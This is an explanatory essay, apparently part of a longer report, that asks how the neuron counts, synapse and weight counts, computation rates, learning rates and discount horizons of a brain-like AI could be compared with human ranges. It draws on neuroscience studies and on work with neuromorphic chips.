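We can directly compare the outputs of the two one-weight networks, though not their weights or optimiser learning rates. If we show each network one example and measure how far its output moves, the result will be the same for any two networks that learn identically, even if their designers wrote them differently. We can do the same with people by asking for a prediction, giving them one new piece of information and asking again. The μP method applies a similar idea inside a network by keeping each update's effect on activity roughly constant.

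In the lever problem, dividing the change in output by the prediction error recovers α, the behavioural learning rate. The same method would work for other kinds of learning if we could say what the output and the error were. Without dividing by the error, we would mistake an expert for a slow learner, because someone who already knows the answer has nothing left to learn from it.

Measuring the change in output still requires someone to choose the questions. A child bitten by a terrier might become much more afraid of that terrier, somewhat more afraid of other dogs and no more afraid of cats. A machine could match the child's change exactly for the terrier but become afraid of every animal. There is a separate change in output for each question, so the result depends on which questions the tester thought of.

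Which learner changed more can also depend on the unit. Suppose one experience raises a person's confidence in something from 50% to 60%, and another raises a machine's confidence from 90% to 99%. In percentage points, the person changed slightly more. In odds, the machine changed much more, with an elevenfold increase from 9:1 to 99:1, while the person went from 1:1 to 1.5:1. A tester can at least measure the person and the machine in the same unit, which she can't do with a synapse and a weight. She must also decide how much counts as one experience, a problem that also arises when people and machines run at different speeds.

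The learning rate also depends on when the tester measures it. Suppose a tester tells a person and a machine that a certain plant is called a velk, a word new to both. A minute later, both can name the plant. If the machine's weights are frozen, it holds the word only in its activity and will lose it when restarted. The person may still remember the word the next day or may forget it within hours, just as many of the human synapses in the dish lost most of their extra strength within 20 minutes. The machine would therefore fall inside the human range if tested after one minute, but would have a measured learning rate of zero if tested after a restart.

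## What in a machine corresponds to a neuron count?

Matching a neuron count requires counting the neurons in human brains and then deciding what to count in the machine. A neuron count looks easier to match than a learning rate because it is a whole number that needs no unit and barely changes from day to day.

### Counting the neurons in a brain

According to *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016), scientists believed for half a century that the human brain had about 100 billion neurons and a trillion glial cells, which support neurons and affect how they work. No clear study supported the figure of 100 billion neurons, and earlier estimates had ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981.

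The figure that replaced it, 86 billion, comes from Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*. They examined the brains of four men, aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, who had died without cognitive impairment. Their method, the isotropic fractionator, took four to six weeks per brain. A detergent breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei intact, and stirring the resulting soup spreads the nuclei evenly. The researchers count the nuclei in a small sample and multiply up to the full volume. They then apply a stain that marks the nuclei of most types of neuron but not those of other cells. For example, if a litre of soup has 10 million nuclei per millilitre, it came from 10 billion cells, and if 300 out of 500 nuclei take the stain, about 6 billion of those cells were neurons.

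The four brains had an average of 86.1 billion neurons. About 69 billion of them, or 80%, were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that makes up 10% of its mass. The cerebral cortex had about 16 billion. Everything else, including the hypothalamus and most of the brainstem, had less than 1% of the neurons, though the stain misses some there. Byrnes locates the innate drives mainly in those two regions. If he is right, a machine could match the human total almost exactly and have nothing that corresponds to the drives.

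In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) objects that four brains can't justify an average as precise as 86 billion. He worked out the four counts from the published statistics as 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion, which give a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average man. The only other whole-brain study he could find used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84 and counted between 62 and 72 billion neurons, which gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion for the average woman.

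Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. The men's brains averaged 1,509 grams and the women's 1,291, and scaling up the women's average neuron count in proportion would bring it to 78.6 billion. But among the five women, heavier brains did not clearly have more neurons. The difference could also come from age or from an unnoticed error in one laboratory.

Roberto Lent, a senior author of the 2009 paper whose group also ran the study of women, defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025) but recommended caution in using it. Von Bartheld also replied, conceding that no two brains are alike but saying he thought rough estimates and ranges were still justified, according to *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), a blog post about the dispute.

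A human range has to describe individuals, and Goriely's intervals describe averages. The usual formula for where one more person is likely to fall is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of people in the sample, and t is a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. For the men this gives 86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1 × √1.25, or roughly 57 to 115 billion. For the women it gives 53 to 82 billion. Both results assume a bell curve, which nobody can check with four or five brains.

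### Two human ranges that don't overlap

Researchers have counted cortical neurons in many more people. Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997), in *Neocortical neuron number in humans*, studied 94 brains from the general Danish population and found an average of 19 billion neurons in women and 23 billion in men. They used stereology, which estimates the total from cell counts in carefully sampled parts of tissue sections. Individuals differed far more than the sexes did, with a range of 14.7 to 32.0 billion reported by Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014) in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*.

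Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, used the isotropic fractionator to count cells in the brains of 43 cognitively healthy people from a São Paulo brain bank. They found an average of 10.2 billion cortical neurons, with no clear difference between the sexes. Pittella (2024), in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, gives the range as 7.2 to 14.4 billion. A person with 14.5 billion cortical neurons would therefore have more than anyone in the Brazilian sample and fewer than anyone in the Danish one.

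Castro-Fonseca and colleagues left out the inner part of the temporal lobe, but that region is too small to explain a twofold difference. The counting methods probably account for much of it. An older stereological study of 111 people, which Pittella also lists, gave a range of 10 to 25 billion, so stereology doesn't always produce figures as high as the Danish ones. An auditor using a human range for cortical neurons would have to name the study it came from.

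Even a perfect neuron count would not be a good measure of what a brain can do. Walløe and colleagues report that a newborn has about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, roughly the adult number. They also report that a harbour porpoise has 15 billion, which is within the human range. Their laboratory counted the porpoise neurons with much the same method as it used for the Danish brains.

### Is one artificial unit a neuron?

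The most obvious counterpart of a neuron is a unit in an artificial network. A typical unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function. Like a neuron, it combines many inputs into one output, which it sends to many others. This similarity partly satisfies the role test, but a unit performs much less computation than a neuron.

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how many layers an artificial network needs to imitate one biological neuron. They fed many random patterns of input to a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, recorded when it fired, and trained artificial networks to predict its output to the millisecond. A close imitation needed five to eight layers. When they removed NMDA receptors from the model neuron, a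 network with a single hidden layer was enough. These receptors make the effect of one input depend on nearby inputs, so a neuron's branches can carry out small computations before the cell body adds up their signals.

One successful network model of a single neuron had seven layers of 128 units each, or 896 units in all. If each of the 16 billion neurons in a human cortex needed that many, matching the cortex would take about 14 trillion units.

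That figure probably doesn't deserve much weight, because using a different kind of unit changes it enormously.

In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues designed an artificial neuron with several slowly fading internal memories. It imitated the same model cell with fewer than ten thousand adjustable numbers, while the earlier networks had needed millions. The number of artificial units needed to imitate a neuron therefore depends on the engineer's choice of unit as well as on the neuron.

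The machine equivalent of a neuron count also depends on how closely the AI has to imitate the brain. The algorithms that a brain-like AGI copies may not need every neuron's output to the millisecond. One conversion rate also cannot cover the whole brain, because most human neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum with only about four main inputs each, while a large cortical neuron has thousands.

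### Weights and synapses

A weight is usually treated as the analogue of a synapse's strength, so it is a better match for a synapse than for a neuron. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives the number of synapses in the human neocortex as about 1.5 × 10¹⁴. That is about 7,000 synapses per neuron, using the average of 21 billion neurons in Pittella's list for the Danish brains.

Estimates of the number of synapses in the whole brain usually lie between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, and they differ partly because of definitions. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result because each synapse belongs to two neurons. Halving is correct if "synapses per neuron" includes both incoming and outgoing synapses. If it includes only incoming ones, each synapse has been counted only once, and halving makes the estimate too small.

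A synapse and a weight may also hold different amounts of information. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated how much a synapse holds. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, and looked for pairs of synapses connecting one neuron's output fibre to the same branch of another neuron. The two synapses in a pair should have had the same history of activity, so any difference in their size measures how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size.

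The paired synapses were very similar in size, although sizes across the block varied about 60-fold. From this, the team calculated that synapses could have about 26 distinguishable sizes. Since 2 to the power of 4.7 is about 26, a synapse could hold about 4.7 bits, nearly five times what Trazzi and Yampolskiy assumed. The estimate is based on a small number of pairs from one region of the rat brain, and it depends on a synapse's size being a guide to its strength. It is also an estimate of capacity, so a synapse may store fewer than 4.7 useful bits.

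Engineers often store each weight in a neural network in 16 bits during training and later round it to 8 or even 4 bits. This cuts the total number of bits by half or more without changing the number of weights, and the network may work nearly as well.

### Operations per second

Some researchers compare the amount of computation instead of matching parts, which works for any design, however little it resembles a network of neurons. The most thorough attempt is Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He put the probability that the task needs more than 10²¹ below 10%.

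One method starts from the synapses. If there are 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per spike gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Another method uses the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which limits a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature to about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second for the brain's raw computing power, though this narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate.

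The synapse-based method can't independently check a synapse count because it starts from one. Its factor of 1 to 100 operations per spike is a judgement about how much of a synapse's chemistry matters, much the same problem that Beniaguev and colleagues faced with whole neurons.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a broader criticism of forecasts that use the brain's computing power to predict when AGI will arrive. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that we can infer very little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that an AGI will need 20 watts.

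This criticism is a less serious problem for Carlsmith's own claim, which is about how much computation would be enough and leaves open whether anyone can write the software, than it is for a human range. A machine whose software is a thousand times less efficient than the brain's could use 10¹⁸ operations per second and be no more capable than a person, while one with more efficient software could stay below 10¹⁵ and be far more capable. Some laws on AI refer to the total number of operations used in training, which is a different quantity from the number per second.

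### One machine, several answers

Imagine a machine with 100 layers of 100,000 units, in which every unit sends its output to every unit in the next layer. Each layer needs 100,000 × 100,000 = 10¹⁰ weights, so the machine has about 10¹² weights but 10⁷ units. Suppose it stores each weight in 16 bits and performs two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, every time it runs an input through all its layers.

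| Quantity in the machine | Quantity in a human | The machine has |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ units | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons | 8,600 times fewer |
| 10¹² weights | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons | 12 times more |
| 10¹² weights | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | 100 to 1,000 times fewer |
| 1.6 × 10¹³ bits in weights | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ bits in synapses | About 30 to 300 times fewer |
| 2 × 10¹³ operations per second, at 10 runs per second | 10¹⁵ operations per second | 50 times fewer |
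| 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 1,000 runs per second | 10¹⁵ operations per second | Twice as many |

The machine's figure is above or below the human one depending on the row, but some rows are better comparisons than others. The role test rules out matching weights with neurons, because a weight connects two units and a neuron is one of the things being connected. Anyone who describes this machine as twelve times bigger than a brain is comparing the machine's connections with the brain's neurons.

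Weights and synapses pass the role test fairly well, and we could adopt one weight per synapse as a conversion rule. But the match has problems with the effect test. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, pointed out in 2023 that large language models had at most about a trillion connections, against the brain's 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. If the effect we care about is how many facts a system can recall, a machine can far exceed the human range with far fewer weights than a brain has synapses.

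### Shared weights and borrowed hardware

The imaginary machine is unusually easy to count because it uses each weight once per run. Many real networks use the same weight in many places. A convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, might slide a filter of nine weights across a picture of a million pixels, combining each pixel with its eight neighbours to produce one output. This gives a million units and about nine million connections, but only nine weights.

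A convolutional network can apply one filter of nine weights at a million positions in an image, which makes nine million connections. An auditor comparing the network with a cortex could count the weights, which better indicate how much the filter has learned, or the connections, which better indicate how much computation it does. The visual cortex can't share weights this way. A million neurons looking at different patches of a scene each need their own synapses, even if they all detect the same kind of edge, so one synapse count has to serve as the measure of both learning and computation.

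Language models share weights similarly, applying the same ones to every word or part of a word in a text. Other designs leave most of their weights idle at any moment. In a mixture-of-experts network, a small component sends each input to a few specialised parts of the network, so a machine with 10¹² weights might use only 5 × 10¹⁰ of them for a given word. The first number is above the human neuron count and the second is below it.

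A neuron is a physical object that does its own computing, but a chip can calculate the output of one unit, store it, and use the same circuits for the next, so counting circuits would greatly underestimate the number of units. A data centre can also run a thousand copies of a machine from one set of weights. Each copy has its own 10⁷ units, so the data centre runs 10¹⁰ units with the same 10¹² weights. Whether that is one large mind or a thousand smaller ones depends on how much information the copies exchange, which can't be determined from the number of weights.

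A designer can even change the count without changing the machine's behaviour. If the designer duplicates every hidden unit in a network and gives each copy the same incoming connections as the original, each unit fed by a hidden layer receives every signal twice. Halving the weights on those connections restores the original totals. The new network computes the same function with twice as many hidden units and about four times as many weights between them. A machine with too few units to fall within the human range could be brought into it this way without gaining any ability.

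Shrinking a network is much harder than enlarging it, because a network that uses all its weights well can't always work as well with fewer. So an upper limit on units or weights restricts what a given design can do, but meeting a lower limit doesn't guarantee any particular ability.

### What changes when a circuit shrinks

The count has a clearer meaning when a machine simulates neurons one by one. Researchers who do this often lack the computing power for the full number, so they build a smaller circuit and adjust it to behave like the original. In *Scalability of asynchronous networks is limited by one-to-one mapping between effective connectivity and correlations* (2015), Sacha van Albada, Moritz Helias and Markus Diesmann worked out how far a circuit can be shrunk this way. They studied networks whose neurons fire irregularly and mostly out of step, as cortical neurons typically do.

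Suppose each neuron receives K connections from the rest of the network, each of strength J. Its average input is proportional to K × J, and the variance of its input is proportional to K × J². If the designer halves K and doubles J, the average stays the same but the variance from these connections doubles. Higher variance means larger fluctuations in the input, which often determine when such a neuron fires.

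The designer can compensate by making the input from outside the network steadier, but only up to a point. Suppose the total variance is 10, with 4 coming from inside the network and 6 from outside. When K is halved and J doubled, the inside part becomes 8, so the outside part has to fall to 2. When K is 40% of its original value, the inside part is 10 and the outside part has to be zero. K can't go any lower, because the outside variance would have to be negative, which is impossible.

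A different adjustment seems to avoid the limit, but it produces the wrong correlations between neurons. If the designer halves K but raises J by only 41%, the variance from inside the network stays at 4. The average input from the network falls to 71% of its old value, and a constant extra input can make up the difference, so every neuron fires at about its old rate. But the neurons now have less influence on one another, and van Albada and colleagues proved that this influence determines how the activity of pairs of neurons rises and falls together over time. Apart from some special cases, a different strength of influence gives a different pattern. In some networks, a change of this kind can turn steady activity into oscillations.

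This circuit would pass a test that checked only firing rates, but it could still learn differently from the original because plasticity often depends on spike timing. Artificial networks have a related problem, since network width affects the best learning rate.

### Ten times more neurons

Byrnes's example of an AGI outside the human distribution has ten times more virtual neurons than would fit in a skull. This is a clear claim if the machine simulates neurons individually. The Danish and Brazilian studies of human neuron counts disagree by a factor of two, and people within each study differ by about as much, but a factor of ten is outside the human range on any of these figures.

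A brain-like AGI could run the brain's learning algorithms using large tables of numbers, without simulating neurons. To say that it had "ten times more virtual neurons" than a person, we would need a rule for converting its units into neurons. The rule could be based, for example, on how many units a version of the machine needs to learn as well as a person. Even without such a rule, we could say that one version of the machine has ten times as many units as another version of the same design.

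Even with simulated neurons, "ten times the human neuron count" could describe several different machines. A machine with ten times the human number of cortical neurons and no cerebellum would have about 163 billion neurons, less than twice the human total. Its designers would also have to choose how many synapses to give each neuron. A cortex with ten times as many neurons would have ten times as many synapses if each neuron kept its usual 7,000 or so, but a hundred times as many if each neuron also connected to ten times as many others.

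These choices affect how the circuit behaves. Suppose each neuron receives inputs from 1,000 others, picked at random from 10,000. Any two neurons will then share about 100 inputs, which tends to make them fire together. If the circuit grows to 100,000 neurons and each still has 1,000 inputs, two neurons will share only about 10, and their activity will be less correlated.

Byrnes also considers whether the greater intelligence that extra neurons bring, whatever form it takes, would systematically change the machine's motivations. He says he doesn't know. Among people, he sees no obvious correlation between intelligence and prosocial goals. He contrasts two very clever people, the mathematician Emmy Noether, who as far as he can tell was a good person all round, and the physicist William Shockley, whom he considers a bad one. He acknowledges that such people also differ in many other ways.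 Even if researchers firmly established whether the two are related in humans, he would be very hesitant to extend the finding far beyond the human range.

Some rough arithmetic supports his hesitation. Suppose that people have an average of 21 billion cortical neurons, with a standard deviation of 4 billion (the second figure is invented). A machine with 210 billion would be about 47 standard deviations above the average. Suppose also that a study of 10,000 people finds no relationship between neuron count and kindness. Each extra standard deviation of neurons could still go with about 0.02 standard deviations more or less kindness. That effect would be too small to notice among humans, but over 47 standard deviations it adds up to about 0.9. If the effect is negative, that is enough to move a person of average kindness into roughly the least kind fifth of the population. This assumes that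 the relationship stays a straight line up to ten times the human average, where no human data can test it.

Engineers could get better evidence by building the same machine design at several sizes, keeping the innate drives fixed, and checking whether its motives change as the number of neurons grows. No one can run that experiment on people. The engineers would still have to decide how to rescale the connections at each size, and a change in motives might come from the rescaling rather than the number of neurons.

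## How do speed and time steps change the numbers?

A neuron count stays the same at any speed, but most of the other quantities involve time. Biologists state rates per second or per event, but programmers usually state settings per step, where a step is one cycle of observing, choosing and updating. The designer decides how long a step lasts, so the same setting can mean different things in two machines that run the same program.

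### From steps to seconds

The discount factor, γ, multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. If a step lasts Δt seconds, a delay of t seconds contains t/Δt steps, so the reward keeps this fraction of its value:

γ^(t/Δt)

We want the fraction to depend on the delay, not on how finely the designer has divided it. Let the time horizon, τ, be the delay after which a reward keeps 1/e of its value, or about 37%. The fraction should then be e^(−t/τ). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for γ gives

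γ = e^(−Δt/τ)

Solving for τ instead turns any γ into a horizon. A γ of 0.99 always gives a horizon of about 99.5 steps, but its duration in real time is proportional to the step length.

| Steps | γ | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 per second | 0.99 | 6.6 seconds |
| 1 per day | 0.99 | About 100 days |
| 15 per second | 0.9999992 | 1 day |

Some engineers already set γ this way. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a paper on controlling an experimental type of engine, fixes the horizon in physical time and calculates γ as 1 − Δt/τ. This gives almost the same result as the exponential formula when steps are short compared with the horizon. For a step of 10 time units and a horizon of 100, it gives 0.9 and the exponential formula gives 0.905.

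Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) point out in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* that an agent becomes short-sighted if a designer speeds it up without changing γ. If an agent with a γ of 0.99 goes from 15 to 1,500 steps per second, its horizon falls to about 0.07 seconds.

### Other settings that depend on the step

For the learning method that Tallec and colleagues studied, both γ and the optimiser's learning rate have to change, with the learning rate shrinking in proportion to the time step. They proved that as the steps get very short, the weights can grow without limit almost immediately if the learning rate shrinks more slowly than this, and stay where they started if it shrinks faster. With the RMSProp optimiser in a very random environment, the learning rate should instead shrink with the square root of the step, so steps 100 times shorter need a rate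 10 times lower.

The behavioural learning rate, α, depends on what triggers an update. If the agent updates after each outcome, as the lever agent does, step length does not matter. If it updates at every step, with an α of 0.1 at 15 steps per second, old information fades to 37% in about 0.6 seconds. However, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* found that animals may not simply count outcomes.

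Speed also changes the relative strength of drives. Suppose a machine receives −0.01 at every step while it is alone and +10 for a compliment. At 15 steps per second, a minute alone totals −9, so one compliment makes up for it. At 1,500 steps per second, a minute alone totals −900. The reward function is the same, but loneliness has become 100 times stronger relative to praise. To prevent this, the designer has to state continuing rewards per second and multiply them by the length of the step, as Tallec and colleagues do, and leave one-off rewards unchanged.

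The length of the time step affects even random behaviour. If an agent with an inverse temperature, β, of 0 walks at one metre per second and flips a coin at each step to go left or right, one flip per second will typically leave it about 10 metres from its starting point after 100 seconds. With 100 flips per second, it will typically be only about 1 metre away, because more of its moves cancel out. β is the same in both cases, but the agent explores much less when it flips more often.

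Tallec and colleagues redesigned the learning method to correct for these effects and tested it on simulated robots at several step lengths. It was fairly robust to step length on a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant", but not clearly so on a running robot called Half-Cheetah. So converting the settings does not guarantee the same behaviour, even in a simulation where the designer knows the exact length of every step.

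### How people discount

To say whether a machine's horizon is human, we need to know how people discount. Most studies find that people do not use a constant γ. Their choices fit a hyperbolic curve better:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the amount, D is the delay, V is what the delayed amount is worth now, and k measures impatience. In *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (1999), Kris Kirby, Nancy Petry and Warren Bickel offered people choices between money now and more money later, and sometimes paid out what they chose. The average k was about 0.013 per day for the comparison group and 0.025 for people with heroin addiction. With a k of 0.013, $100 in 77 days is worth $50 now.

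A hyperbolic curve has no single time horizon. At a delay of D days, it falls as steeply as an exponential curve with a horizon of 1/k + D days. For someone with a k of 0.013, that horizon is 77 days for rewards in the near future and 442 days for rewards a year away. In an agent that acts once a day, these horizons correspond to a γ of 0.987 and 0.998.

This affects choices as well as numbers. Offered $100 now or $130 in 30 days, the same person takes the $100, because the later sum is worth only about $94 to them. If we add a year to both delays, the two sums are worth about $17 and $21, so the person prefers to wait for the $130. An agent with a constant γ can't reproduce both choices, because adding a year multiplies both values by the same factor and so never changes its preference.

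People also differ widely in how steeply they discount later rewards. The questionnaire that Kirby and colleagues used covers values of k from 0.00016 to 0.25, which correspond to initial horizons of about 17 years and 4 days. Someone at the patient end is about indifferent between $78 today and $80 in 162 days, while someone at the impatient end is indifferent between $20 today and $55 in a week. Across the studies that Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue reviewed in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002), implied annual discount rates ran from −6% (a slight preference for later rewards) to infinity. Dopamine scans do little to explain the differences in discounting between healthy people.

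For a machine that takes 15 steps per second, the questionnaire's whole range converts to discount factors (γ) between 0.9999998 and 0.9999999999. Rounded to six decimal places, these are all 1.000000, even for people whose horizons differ 1,600-fold, so an auditor should compare horizons instead of discount factors.

She also needs to specify the reward. In *Are people really more patient than other animals?* (2009), Koji Jimura and colleagues found that thirsty volunteers discounted drinks delayed by up to a minute. Someone with a 77-day horizon for money would discount it by only about 0.001% over a minute. One person can therefore have very different horizons for money and drinks, and neither gives that person's "real" discount factor.

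### Dopamine neurons with different horizons

A hyperbolic curve could come from a brain that discounts exponentially at several speeds at once. Suppose one neuron multiplies a reward's value by 0.5 for each second of delay and another multiplies it by 0.9. Their average falls by 30% in the first second, mostly because of the first neuron. After ten seconds that neuron contributes almost nothing, so the average falls by only about 10% in the next second. The percentage drop shrinks over time, as it does in a hyperbolic curve, even though each neuron discounts exponentially.

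In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) looked for such neurons in mice. Each of four odours signalled that water would arrive after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The researchers analysed how strongly 50 individual dopamine neurons from eight mice responded to each odour. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew.

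An exponential curve fitted single neurons better than a hyperbolic one. The discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A neuron one standard deviation below the mean has a horizon of about 1 second, and a neuron one standard deviation above it has a horizon of almost 4 seconds.

The researchers also estimated discount factors in a different task, in which mice watched a virtual corridor move past until they reached a reward. The average over 90 neurons was 0.42, again with a wide spread. For 43 neurons that they recorded in both tasks, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.45. This suggests that the discount factor is partly a property of the neuron, though the correlation is low enough that the task could still matter a lot.

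Several horizons can be more useful than one. With a γ of 0.9, a reward of 0.35 now and a reward of 1 in ten steps both have a value of 0.35. A machine that also learns values with a γ of 0.5 can distinguish the two rewards, because those values are 0.35 for the immediate reward and 0.001 for the delayed one. In simulations by Masset and colleagues, agents with three discount factors did better than agents with one at tasks of this kind.

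Other work supports this. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in rats have shorter horizons towards the upper, outer part of the striatum and longer ones lower down. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* gives examples from two presumed dopamine neurons in monkeys, with γ values of 0.66 and 0.00. The monkey values are per trial, so comparing them with the mouse figures requires knowing how long a trial lasts.

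If the brain works this way, copying the spread of horizons and the rule that combines them would match it better than copying a single discount factor. A machine that used the average discount factor of the two neurons above, 0.7 per second, would keep only 3% of a reward's value after ten seconds, but the two neurons together would keep 17%. Nobody knows the combining rule, and Masset and colleagues leave open how the brain changes the mixture to suit a task and what serotonin contributes.

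Copying the spread might not be enough to copy the behaviour either. The researchers used the mice's licking before the reward to measure how the animals discounted delays, and found no correlation with the neurons' discount factors. The neurons' horizons were also only seconds long, whereas people discount money over months. And the analysis assumes that dopamine carries a reward prediction error, which Jeong and colleagues dispute.

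### Which clock counts?

Suppose a machine thinks 100 times faster than a person, and its designers want it to be as patient as an ordinary person. They choose an initial horizon of 77 days and, for simplicity, ignore the hyperbolic shape. They still have to decide which clock to use to measure the 77 days.

The designers could measure time by the wall clock (world time), by internal steps, or by experiences. Brains have no internal steps, but if we treat a person as taking 15 per second for convenience, 77 days contain about 100 million steps. A machine running at 1,500 steps per second takes that many in about 18 hours. If a person has 20 conversations a day, 77 days contain 1,540 conversations, and a machine that holds 20,000 a day reaches that number in less than two hours.

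| What the designers match | Person | Machine's horizon in world time | What $100 due in a week is worth to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| World time | 77 days | 77 days | $91 |
| Internal steps | 100 million steps | 18 hours | 1 cent |
| Conversations | 1,540 conversations | 1.8 hours | Practically nothing |

Each of these machines has a human value on one clock. The right clock depends on which effect someone wants to preserve. A supervisor who wants the machine to care about next week's consequences should use world time. But in that week the machine can do as much thinking as a person does in almost two years. Measured by its own thinking, its horizon is 21 years, longer than the 17 years at the patient end of the questionnaire. It could therefore be as patient as an ordinary person when dealing with people, but more patient than almost anyone when planning privately.

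Learning rates raise the same question. With an α of 0.1 per conversation, half of an old expectation disappears after about seven conversations, which take the person about eight hours and the machine about half a minute. If a supervisor checked the machine's opinions every evening, an ordinary human learning rate would produce a thousand times more change between checks than she was used to.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes currently favours building a truth-seeking AGI that would think about the dangers of superintelligent AI, perhaps 100 times faster than he can, and explain the options to people. He also hopes that its temperament would be "vaguely in the human distribution", towards the nerdy end. If temperament includes patience, or how quickly someone changes their mind, that hope has no definite meaning until someone chooses which clock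 to measure these traits by.

As Byrnes also notes, human social instincts have always developed in people who grew up at human speed. The three clocks show why it would be hard to give a fast machine a matching childhood. At 100 times human speed, the machine could get through 18 years' worth of steps in 66 days. A carer who spent three hours a day with it would give it about 200 hours of company in that time, while a child would get about 20,000 hours over 18 years. Raising the machine for 18 years of world time would give it as many hours of company as the child, but it would live through 1,800 years' worth of steps. Simulated carers could keep up with the machine, but it would then grow up without human company.

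The designers could instead run the machine at human speed until it grew up, which would take 18 years. The clocks would then agree throughout its childhood. If the designers later sped it up, its instincts would have to work in conditions they had not developed in.

### A chip that runs ten thousand times too fast

Engineers who build chips that imitate neurons routinely convert biological times. BrainScaleS, a family of chips from Heidelberg University, imitates spiking neurons with analog circuits, whose voltages rise and fall much as a neuron's do. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (Schmidt, Montes and colleagues, 2023) describes the first generation, which puts almost 200,000 neuron circuits on a silicon disc 20 centimetres across and typically runs 10,000 times faster than biology.

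The first step in the conversion is to divide biological time constants by the speed-up factor. A neuron's membrane time constant sets how quickly its voltage returns to rest. *Accelerated physical emulation of Bayesian inference in spiking neural networks* (2018) gives the example of a 10-millisecond constant that becomes 1 microsecond on the chip. If every time constant shrinks by the same factor and the inputs speed up to match, the voltage follows the same curve, only faster.

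The second part is calibration. Manufacturing leaves small differences between circuits, so the same digital setting makes two neurons behave differently. For the refractory period, the brief pause after a spike during which a neuron can't fire again, the engineers make each neuron fire continuously, try seven settings and measure how the gap between spikes changes. They then fit the formula

I = 1 / (c₀ + c₁τ_ref)

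where τ_ref is the refractory period, I is the setting that produces it, and c₀ and c₁ are two constants for that neuron. Suppose we want a biological refractory period of 2 milliseconds, or 0.2 microseconds on the chip. If c₀ is 0.001 and c₁ is 0.02, the setting is 200. For a neighbouring neuron with a c₁ of 0.015, it is 250. (The constants are invented.) A database stores the constants and does the conversion automatically, so the user can enter biological values.

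This is a full conversion rule, and it can be tested, because the engineers can measure whether each neuron on the chip behaves as specified. It works because the chip implements the same equations as a standard model of a neuron, so each biological quantity in the model has a counterpart in the circuit, with a known unit. No such shared equation connects a person's serotonin with a machine's γ. The chip's conversion still starts from a model neuron, so someone would have to measure real neurons to find out which values are human.

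Calibration also leaves errors. Schmidt and colleagues could set the resting voltage more precisely than the refractory period. Calibrating the synapses one by one would have taken too long, so they used an average for each disc.

Working back from a neuron's behaviour to its settings is harder. In *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel (2026) tried this on the second-generation chip, running it at 1,000 times biological speed. They trained a neural network to estimate, from a recording, seven settings that would reproduce it. The results usually came close to the target, but a wide range of values remained plausible for the setting that controls how much each spike slows the neuron down, so two neurons could behave almost identically with noticeably different values of it.

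Speeding up a circuit does not give it more connections. According to *Constructive community race* (2025), one team wanted to run a well-known model of a small piece of cortex on the first-generation system, but the model needed more synapses than the disc's 43 million, so they had to scale it down. Van Albada and colleagues showed that this kind of scaling can change how the neurons fire together.

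The largest mismatch in speed is with the outside world. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) notes that these circuits can't produce time constants long enough to interact with their surroundings in real time. Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues explain in *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture* (2020) that the circuits can't simply be slowed down or paused because they are analog. They sped up the surroundings instead, running a simplified game of Pong and a simulated insect on the chip itself and building a robot with parts light enough to move at roughly the chip's pace.

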